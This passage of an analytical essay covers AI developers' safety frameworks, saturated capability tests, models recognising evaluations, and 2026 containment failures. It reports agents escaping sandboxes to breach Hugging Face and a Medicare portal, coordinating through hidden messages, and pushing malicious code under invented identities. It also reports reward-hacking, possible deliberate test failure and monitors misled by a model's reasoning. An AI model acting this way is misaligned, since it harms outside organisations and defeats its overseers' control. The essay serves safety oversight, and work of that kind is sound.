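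OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of its framework by early December 2026. In August it said only that it would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do. The best hint so far is *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November overview, which has separate sections on containment during research, testing and monitoring in internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A framework organised this way would set rules for the stage that version 2 largely left out.

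It is also unclear who will do the work. The beta made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework and reporting monthly to the company's leadership and board. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind's smaller steps

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, set Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Without extra protection, a model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company aimed to run early-warning tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

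Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework recommended how much security to apply at each critical level and began to cover deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. Eleven months before OpenAI announced its changes, version 3.0 added manipulation to the risks covered and extended the company's safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch a growing risk before a model reaches a critical level. For example, if the critical level is the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack alone, a tracked level might cover a model that can do most of the steps but needs an expert for the hardest one. When a model crosses the lower level, staff have time to study the danger and prepare protections.

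OpenAI's old Medium level could have served the same purpose. A lower level also avoids part of the problem with Anthropic's sixfold buffer, because testers can check what a model does now instead of predicting what it will do with more compute. They still have to guess how much warning the lower level gives them. If models improve faster than expected, a model could pass both levels between two tests.

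| Change | Months since the previous version | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | 9 | Early work with version 1.0, and an AI summit in Paris the following week |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | 16 | Models close to the High level and more frequent releases |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 7½ | Wider concern about manipulation and loss of control |
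| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 7 | A need for earlier warning |
| OpenAI's separate governance framework, May 2026 | New document | Laws in California and the EU |
| OpenAI's planned revision, announced August 2026 | 16 | Astra's test results and the Hugging Face breach |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 22-fold in sixteen months and nearly fivefold in eight. Google DeepMind's shorter interval between versions therefore meant less change to address in each revision. The first version of its framework came out four days before the Seoul AI summit, and the second shortly before the Paris one. OpenAI (2025) also reported on its framework before the Paris summit, as part of the commitments it had made at earlier summits. The summits gave both companies public deadlines, though the dates alone don't prove that the summits caused the revisions.

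In Version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promised a review at least once a year. A review was due in April 2026, four months before Astra's results, but no new version followed, and the promise did not require one. The revision rules are stricter for the governance framework, a legal document, than for the framework that OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI must assess the governance framework every twelve months and publish the reasons for any important change within 30 days.

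Some old reference points are worth keeping. OpenAI judges a model's help with biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021, and its help with research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, small increases could add up to a large danger without any single increase looking serious. Fixed baselines prevent this, although testers will find it harder each year to recreate how people worked without newer AI tools.

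### Copying or a common problem?

The frameworks share a basic plan, and the companies acknowledge borrowing some of it. OpenAI's beta praised other companies' Responsible Scaling Policies. In version 2, one footnote says OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and another says Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks. The governance framework credits METR with the original proposal.

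Governments encouraged the same plan. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, described how developers could set thresholds in advance, specify protections for each and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. OpenAI says it also works with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to reach a shared understanding of how people might misuse models.

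Each company seems to have done some thinking of its own. OpenAI set the trigger for new tests at a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at fourfold and Google DeepMind at sixfold. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind both chose a three-month interval for catching improvements from fine-tuning, which looks more like borrowing. The companies later disagreed about whether persuasion belonged in a framework.

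Companies that share a plan may also share its gaps. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. But the two companies were testing similar models in similar ways, so they could have made the same mistake without copying each other.

Scores from December 2025 give some evidence of how far the copying went. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

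If the companies had copied each other's best ideas, the top score would have been much closer to 52%. They seem to have copied the general structure but left out many of the stronger practices, perhaps because those cost more or restrict them more. Copying could not have raised a score above 52%, because no company had fully written down what the remaining 48% covers. The scores measure the documents against standards from other industries, some of which may suit AI poorly, and a company can do more or less than its framework promises.

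*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wants the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, governments and international bodies. He proposed this in September, less than three weeks after OpenAI said its own framework needed to change.

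## What do developers do when a capability test stops giving clear answers?

An auditor can enforce a capability threshold only if a test shows which side of it a model is on. Many early tests, including the quick biology ones, were rule-out tests. A model that failed was probably safe, but one that passed was not necessarily dangerous. A pass is weak evidence of danger if many harmless models also pass.

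Suppose ten models in every hundred are dangerous, and all ten pass the test. While models are weak, perhaps 30 of the 90 harmless ones also pass. Testers can rule out danger in the 60 models that fail, and a model that passes has a 25% chance of being dangerous (10 in 40), up from 10% before the test. Later, models improve until 85 of the 90 harmless ones pass. Now only five models fail, and one that passes has a 10.5% chance of being dangerous (10 in 95), so testers learn almost nothing. The share of dangerous models probably rises as well, but testers can't detect that with a test nearly every model passes.

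### Biology tests that strong models pass

In February 2026 Anthropic published the scores on which it had based its biology decisions. In the most expensive test, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In the cheaper tests, models worked through long virology tasks or answered multiple-choice virology questions.

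| Test | Line | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | 2.8 times the score without Claude | 1.7 times (Sonnet 4) | 2.53 times (Opus 4) |
| First long virology task | 0.8 | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Second long virology task | 0.8 | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the human experts' score | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) |

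The first three tests still worked on Anthropic's weaker models, which fell below the threshold and kept their ordinary safeguards. For Opus 4, the planning trial was inconclusive. Plans written with its help scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, a range that included the threshold equivalent of 70%. Every participant also made critical errors.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. It gives the stricter safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4 and saves the expensive trial for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible way to spend money, since another trial of a strong model would not change which safeguards it received. But it left Anthropic without a trial result for the model that could help an attacker most, which the company would want if the safeguards failed or if it had to decide whether they were strict enough.

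The safeguards did fail in one place, the contractor chats that ran without filters. After finding that gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When a company relies on a safeguard because no test can clear the model, its risk rating depends on that safeguard working, whereas a model cleared by a test would keep its low rating even if the filters broke.

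### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic did not name the wet-lab trial it had supported, but one that fits the description came out six days before the company called its biology evidence ambiguous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

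Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

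So the models may have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion, but a very large effect looks unlikely. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should design these trials to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. By that standard, Hong and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices dangerous in a laboratory within eight weeks.

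But by publication, six months after the last session, developers had released stronger models. Participants had also struggled to get the best out of the older models, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Stronger models, or users with more practice than the four hours of training in this trial, might do better.

Tests on a computer gave a very different impression. A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's senior authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat those with only the internet, and beat experts on some biosecurity tasks. The obvious explanation is that models help much more with knowledge than with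 handling cells and equipment, but experts disagree about how much practical skill an attacker would need.

Amazon found a similar gap within a single study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people with a little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. On one measure, the AI gave expert-level instructions in all four areas. But by criteria the researchers had set in advance, it substantially improved people's plans only in the radiological area, so a company that treated expert-level instructions as proof of danger would have been wrong about the other three.

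Anthropic left radiological weapons out of its February assessment on the grounds that attackers in this area lack materials more than knowledge. Amazon's result does not refute this, because people can write a good plan without obtaining any materials.

To avoid the delay, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to the help people actually get, then predicting a new model's effect from its scores alone. Researchers would run human trials only as spot checks, or when a prediction crossed a limit. This would be much faster, but it only works if the benchmarks aren't saturated. On a saturated benchmark, a better model gets the same score as the last one, and so the same prediction.

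For novel weapons, which have a separate threshold, Anthropic has turned to exercises with expert teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Working days saved has no maximum, so the exercise can keep measuring gains after a quiz would have saturated. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what number would have triggered it. Without that number, the exercise commits the company to less than the old tests did.

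### From research tasks to staff opinion

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability similarly stopped giving clear answers, but this time the company had less other evidence to rely on. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of one internal suite, in which models improved machine-learning code and trained small models. A second suite was made of scaled-down research projects. Anthropic had set its threshold for ruling out the capability at 0.6, the level the suite's designer judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company therefore needed another reason to think the model couldn't do a researcher's job.

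That reason came largely from a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better software around it, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know the company's priorities well enough to choose between tasks.

These observations are useful because automated tests rarely last a week. Anthropic also chose people from a wider range of jobs than in earlier surveys, which had focused on heavy users. But the same 16 people estimated their productivity gains at anywhere from 30% to 700%, so they were not measuring the same thing in the same way. Even if they were a random sample, a unanimous answer would not have been surprising with as many as 17% of the whole staff disagreeing. They also worked for the company whose safety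 case depended on their answers.

Another response is to ask only whether a new model is stronger than an older one. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that, when it launched Opus 4.5 the previous November, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Its rule for biology safeguards works the same way, with Opus 4 as the reference. This comparison is a good substitute for a threshold that nobody can measure, provided the safeguards are not too burdensome, because some models will get them unnecessarily. It does not help a company decide when a model needs even stronger safeguards.

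The rest of the task suite stopped being a useful measure in April, when Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the model's system card. One task, making a piece of code run faster, had no fixed maximum score, but its scores were still a poor guide to progress. Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speed-up, the newer Opus 4.6 only 190-fold, and Mythos Preview 399-fold.

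Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company kept Model 2 for internal use.

The same report introduced a harder test, CoBench, in which models try to find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3% of the problems, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench again gives outsiders a score they can compare with the next model's, which the survey did not.

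Anthropic left out every problem that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the test probably understates that model's ability. Mythos 5 is a fairer comparison, and Model 2 beat it by 12.5 points. Yet Model 2 was ahead by only about a month's progress on Anthropic's index of general capability. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not give it a full set of general skills. If so, a developer watching only the general index would have missed most of the improvement in the ability it was worried about.

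Staff opinions had also changed. Mowshowitz reports that many engineers now thought models might replace junior employees within several months. The change took only half a year, though the question was not identical to the one asked in February.

### Scores that depend on the set-up

A score can also change when the model stays the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work when it acts as an agent. Gringras registered the main design in advance and scored 60,112 responses.

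Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. It splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and combines the replies. It usually left the multiple-choice options out of what it sent, so the copies were answering a different kind of question from the one in the benchmark.

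In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras asked identical questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised safety scores by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 for sycophancy, and lowered general knowledge scores by 9.2. Some of this may come from the marking, because software scored the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open ones. That would still be a problem for anyone relying on the scores, since developers have to choose some way of marking.

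Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. A developer therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

Gringras measured everyday behaviour, so the size of these format effects may not carry over to tests of dangerous ability. But Opus 4.6 passed Anthropic's research threshold by only 0.013. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the smallest significant format effect was more than three times that margin. When METR switched software, o3's measured time horizon fell by a sixth, which suggests that the way a test is run can affect measures of ability too.

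Gringras recommends testing each model in every configuration people will use. That could become expensive, as six models in four configurations make 24 combinations. Anthropic has partly addressed the problem in other ways. It told staff in its survey to allow for better software, and it first tried Model 2 on a small scale in parts of the company with tighter controls. A pilot like this shows how a model behaves with real tools on real work, but the developer has to give the model some access before collecting that evidence.

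### Models that recognise a test

Testers also have to consider whether a model knows that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. The figure does not show how often this changed the model's behaviour. It would also be more informative alongside the rate during ordinary work, because a model that suspects a test everywhere can't distinguish tests from ordinary work.

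Anthropic used a narrower measure, counting cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

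Anthropic has tested whether labelling a task as a test changes a model's behaviour. It trained an early copy of Opus 4.8 to exploit the systems that grade its work, then gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. According to Mowshowitz, the copy cheated significantly less when the task was labelled as a test of cheating, and often reasoned that the test called for not cheating. The label made little difference to the version without this training. Because Anthropic deliberately trained the copy to misbehave, the result can't be applied directly to released models, but testers could compare any model's behaviour with and without the label.

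Without such a comparison, good results are hard to interpret. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity test. AISI (2026) found that newer models behaved better in reconstructions of the test but also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

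In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

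Awareness could also undermine rule-out tests of ability, if a dangerous model recognised the test and failed on purpose. Suppose two of the ten dangerous models in the earlier example did this. While models are weak, 62 fail and only two of those, about 3%, are dangerous. Once models are strong enough that 85 of the harmless ones pass, only seven fail and two of those, or 29%, are dangerous, compared with 9% of the models that pass. Developers should therefore investigate when a strong model fails an easy test, even though the same result would have cleared a weaker model.

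OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and it no longer relies on fixed tests alone. It also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test, but it also has access to real systems, so the monitoring has to catch problems quickly.

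### The case for keeping old tests

Developers have good reasons to keep running a test that can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in their best models. Automated tests cost little to run, and some old ones can still measure improvement. Every model in Anthropic's table beat the human experts on the virology questions with images, so the test could no longer show that a model knew less than an expert. But the best score was only 48.3%, which left room to measure further gains. Anthropic kept the test and labelled the scores as a measure of the trend.

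Old tests also help Anthropic apply its newer rules, because deciding whether a model is at least as capable as Opus 4 requires results for both on the same tests. Smaller models still fail some of the old tests, and an unexpected failure by a large model is worth knowing about.

A test is less useful for comparing models once they score close to the maximum. Two very different models can both score 98%, and the remaining 2% may be faulty questions. Someone looking at a chart of those scores could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped. To compare scores over time, testers must also keep the format and software fixed, but a good safety test should use whatever set-up brings out the most ability. A developer that wants both has to run the old set-up for comparison and the best current one for safety decisions. When it replaces a test, it should run the old and new tests on several of the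 same models so that it can link the two sets of scores.

Keeping an old test is a sign of entrenchment only if its score still decides what the developer does. For Anthropic's strongest models, this was no longer true in either biology or AI research. Judgement has replaced the scores, and Mowshowitz now expects leading developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. That may lead to good decisions for a while, but when a developer fixes a test and a threshold in advance, outsiders can at least see when it departs from them.

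## Did containment keep pace with what models can do?

To find out what an agent can do, testers have to give it tools and often some network access, so a test of dangerous abilities can itself do damage. This was hardly a concern with early chatbots, because they only answered testers' questions, and the answers had no effect outside the conversation unless a person acted on them.

That arrangement began to go out of date before any developer had published a safety framework. In March 2023, OpenAI started giving some ChatGPT users a web browser and a tool for running code. Anthropic began letting Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and in February 2025 it released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The early models were too weak for this to matter much, since GPT-4 could manage software tasks of only a few minutes. But in 2026, Anthropic's models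 broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's assessment of the incidents found that each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, with no human input along the way.

Test environments gained new tools, and by 2026 OpenAI's research environment could give an agent a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI set the limits on network access according to its "understanding of the threat at the time", as it explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, but that understanding was out of date by summer 2026.

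### A closed sandbox with a shared service

ExploitGym is a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, though agents could get software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. The company had tested this sandbox. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability.

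OpenAI was counting on agents without a direct internet connection to stay offline, and on agents in separate sandboxes to work separately. Both assumptions failed when agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, used it to reach the internet and left messages there for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same work, counted about 1,200 agents involved between 7 and 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

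OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of incident response did not learn how serious it was |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the messages, and advised that the run need not stop |
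| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service | Staff took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got online again and broke into Hugging Face | None, because its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests, link them to Hugging Face and disclose the breach |

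The decision of 27 June resembles an early step in the normalization of deviance at NASA. Responders saw a warning, worked out roughly what it was and let the run continue. One such decision isn't a pattern, and OpenAI took the service offline eight days later. But the repair dealt mainly with flaws that agents had already used, and the agents found another way out the day after tests resumed.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the older system would have done, because OpenAI had since improved its monitor using lessons from the incident.

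### A question about medical spending

The Medicare breach began with a research task, not a hacking exercise. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

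Running without safeguards is easier to defend in a hacking test, because filters would hide the ability testers want to measure. Here, OpenAI seems to have assumed that an agent with a harmless task would access only the data it had permission to see.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of earlier runs prompted by the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

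According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Wanting the full facts was reasonable, but the agency could not fix a flaw it did not know about, and its staff found the flaw still there in mid-September. Australia's government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

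### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth case, from January. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst of the four, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

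The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left its internet connection open so that agents could download tools and so that it could see what a capable human attacker could do with the same model. With the developers' agreement, it had also switched off their cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10 runs, about a fifth of the 43 it took part in. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented people to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer rejected it.

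AISI's account contains the most direct admission of applying a judgement made for weaker models to stronger ones. AISI had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it was unclear whether safety-trained models needed that instruction.

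The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked another company during a test. An evaluator could reasonably have paused after the announcement, but four days is a short time to react, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed sandbox, which is a different problem from leaving one open.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | What led to the discovery | Disclosed |
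|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | A security alert, followed by a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach | 10 September, to the agency |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | After 23 July | Anthropic's review after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | An alert from general security monitoring | 4 August |

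Apart from the Medicare case, disclosure came within about a week of discovery. Detection took much longer, and Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI and Anthropic found their older cases only because another incident prompted them to look. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered had not noticed either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

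In April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI similarly monitored most internal coding work but not the tests that went wrong. Both companies had strengthened protections where they expected trouble, and they seem to have thought of tests more as a way to discover danger than as something that could be dangerous.

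### Mistake, haste or a deliberate choice

Claude got online in Anthropic's four cases because the environments were misconfigured, and Anthropic is probably right that none of the cases would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. But such a mistake mattered much less when a model could do little with an open connection, so checking for it became more important as models improved. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. Misconfiguration does not explain AISI's decision to allow internet access or the flaws in OpenAI's sandbox, which OpenAI had tested.

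Faulty tasks played a part in more than one incident. In some of AISI's runs, an error led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without that error. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An unsolvable question is harmless in a chatbot test because the model gets it wrong and goes on to the next one. An agent that can work for a day may keep trying, including in systems it has no permission to access. Evaluators kept including such tasks, or failed to remove them, after it was no longer safe to assume that a model would simply give up.

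There are some signs of haste. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after it opened a security incident over the package service. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. But it then froze changes to those environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, which suggests that it does sometimes slow down. Commercial pressure is also a poor explanation for AISI's open connection, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

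The deliberate choice to test without safeguards explains more of what was missing, but not all of it. With filters on, testers might clear a model that would be dangerous once someone bypassed the filters, and that reason is as good now as it was in 2023. But a monitor that watches a run and stops it when the model leaves the agreed targets would barely affect a measurement of what the model can do within them, and neither would an instruction to leave outside systems alone.

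OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product. Some of that software might also lower test scores, so evaluators would have to check for this before adopting all of it.

Whether this amounts to entrenchment depends on how hard the arrangements were to change. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it promised a stricter set-up within a week of the alert, so difficulty is a weak explanation for its delay. Nobody had set a point at which AISI had to review its old judgement, and that kind of neglect can keep a practice in place as long as real difficulty can. The set-up may also have lasted because, in AISI's words, these configuration choices were "common practice in frontier AI evaluations", and an evaluator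 has less reason to question a set-up that others share.

OpenAI's sandbox is a better candidate. Many kinds of research depended on the shared package service, and removing it after the breach was part of an effort that took a good deal of engineering work and delayed research. Some staff had known since late May that agents were getting online. So the condition had failed, people inside the company could have acted on it, and change was difficult. But OpenAI has not said that this difficulty influenced anyone's decision in May or June, and its account blames poor escalation. The sandbox would have stayed open whether the warning never reached someone who could close it or that person refused to take on the work, and only internal records could show which happened.

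### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic left 133 million contractor chats unprotected until April 2026 because its bioweapon filters were not running on that traffic, not because models had outgrown the filters. The company took about eleven months to notice, according to ai.rud.is. When it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" in February, the gap had been open for about nine months.

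The Next Web considers this the most serious disclosure in the August Risk Report, ahead of the higher misalignment rating that drew most of the press coverage. The users were contractors, not the general public, which presumably limited the danger. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad and was more surprised that Anthropic chose to publish them.

The gap went unnoticed because Anthropic trusted a safeguard without checking that it was on, much as it had trusted its partner's sandboxes to be closed. This is not a case of entrenchment, because no one defended the gap or found it too burdensome to close. A regular count of the conversations passing through the filters would probably have revealed it within days. The gap also makes comparing written policies less informative, since Anthropic's framework required these protections throughout.

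### Stricter sandboxes and better-behaved models

All three organisations changed their arrangements within weeks. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. It then moved risky work into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, so that one failure should not let an agent out. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. AISI staff must now justify internet access for each cyber test that uses it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour.

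Anthropic's new rules for outside testers do the most to make people recheck old assumptions. Cyber tests run without internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each test. They should first have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and should confirm that every task has a solution. Prompts must state what the model may and may not touch, and a monitor must watch the run in real time. If testers follow these rules, they will recheck the sandbox against each stronger model before testing it. However, outside partners must do most of this work, and Anthropic has not said how it will confirm that they do.

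Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records of its earlier incidents and found that those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's persistent arguments that its surroundings were simulated convinced them.

Newer models also misbehave less often. In a simulated copy of one incident, the model could solve the exercise only by going outside the limits set for it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

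The fall from 80% to 30% is a big improvement in the models' restraint, but it provides little evidence about whether a sandbox would contain a model that tried hard to leave. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this exercise, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

The lower rate, even if accurate, is still high enough to make containment necessary. Anthropic notes that evaluators run cyber tests many thousands of times. At a rate of 30%, a batch as large as AISI's 122 runs would include about 37 with a severely harmful action, and a thousand runs would include about 300. An exercise that a model can solve within the rules should produce fewer such runs, but the Hugging Face breach showed that one opening can be enough for a breach when agents share what they find.

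## What happens when a number chosen for early models is written into law?

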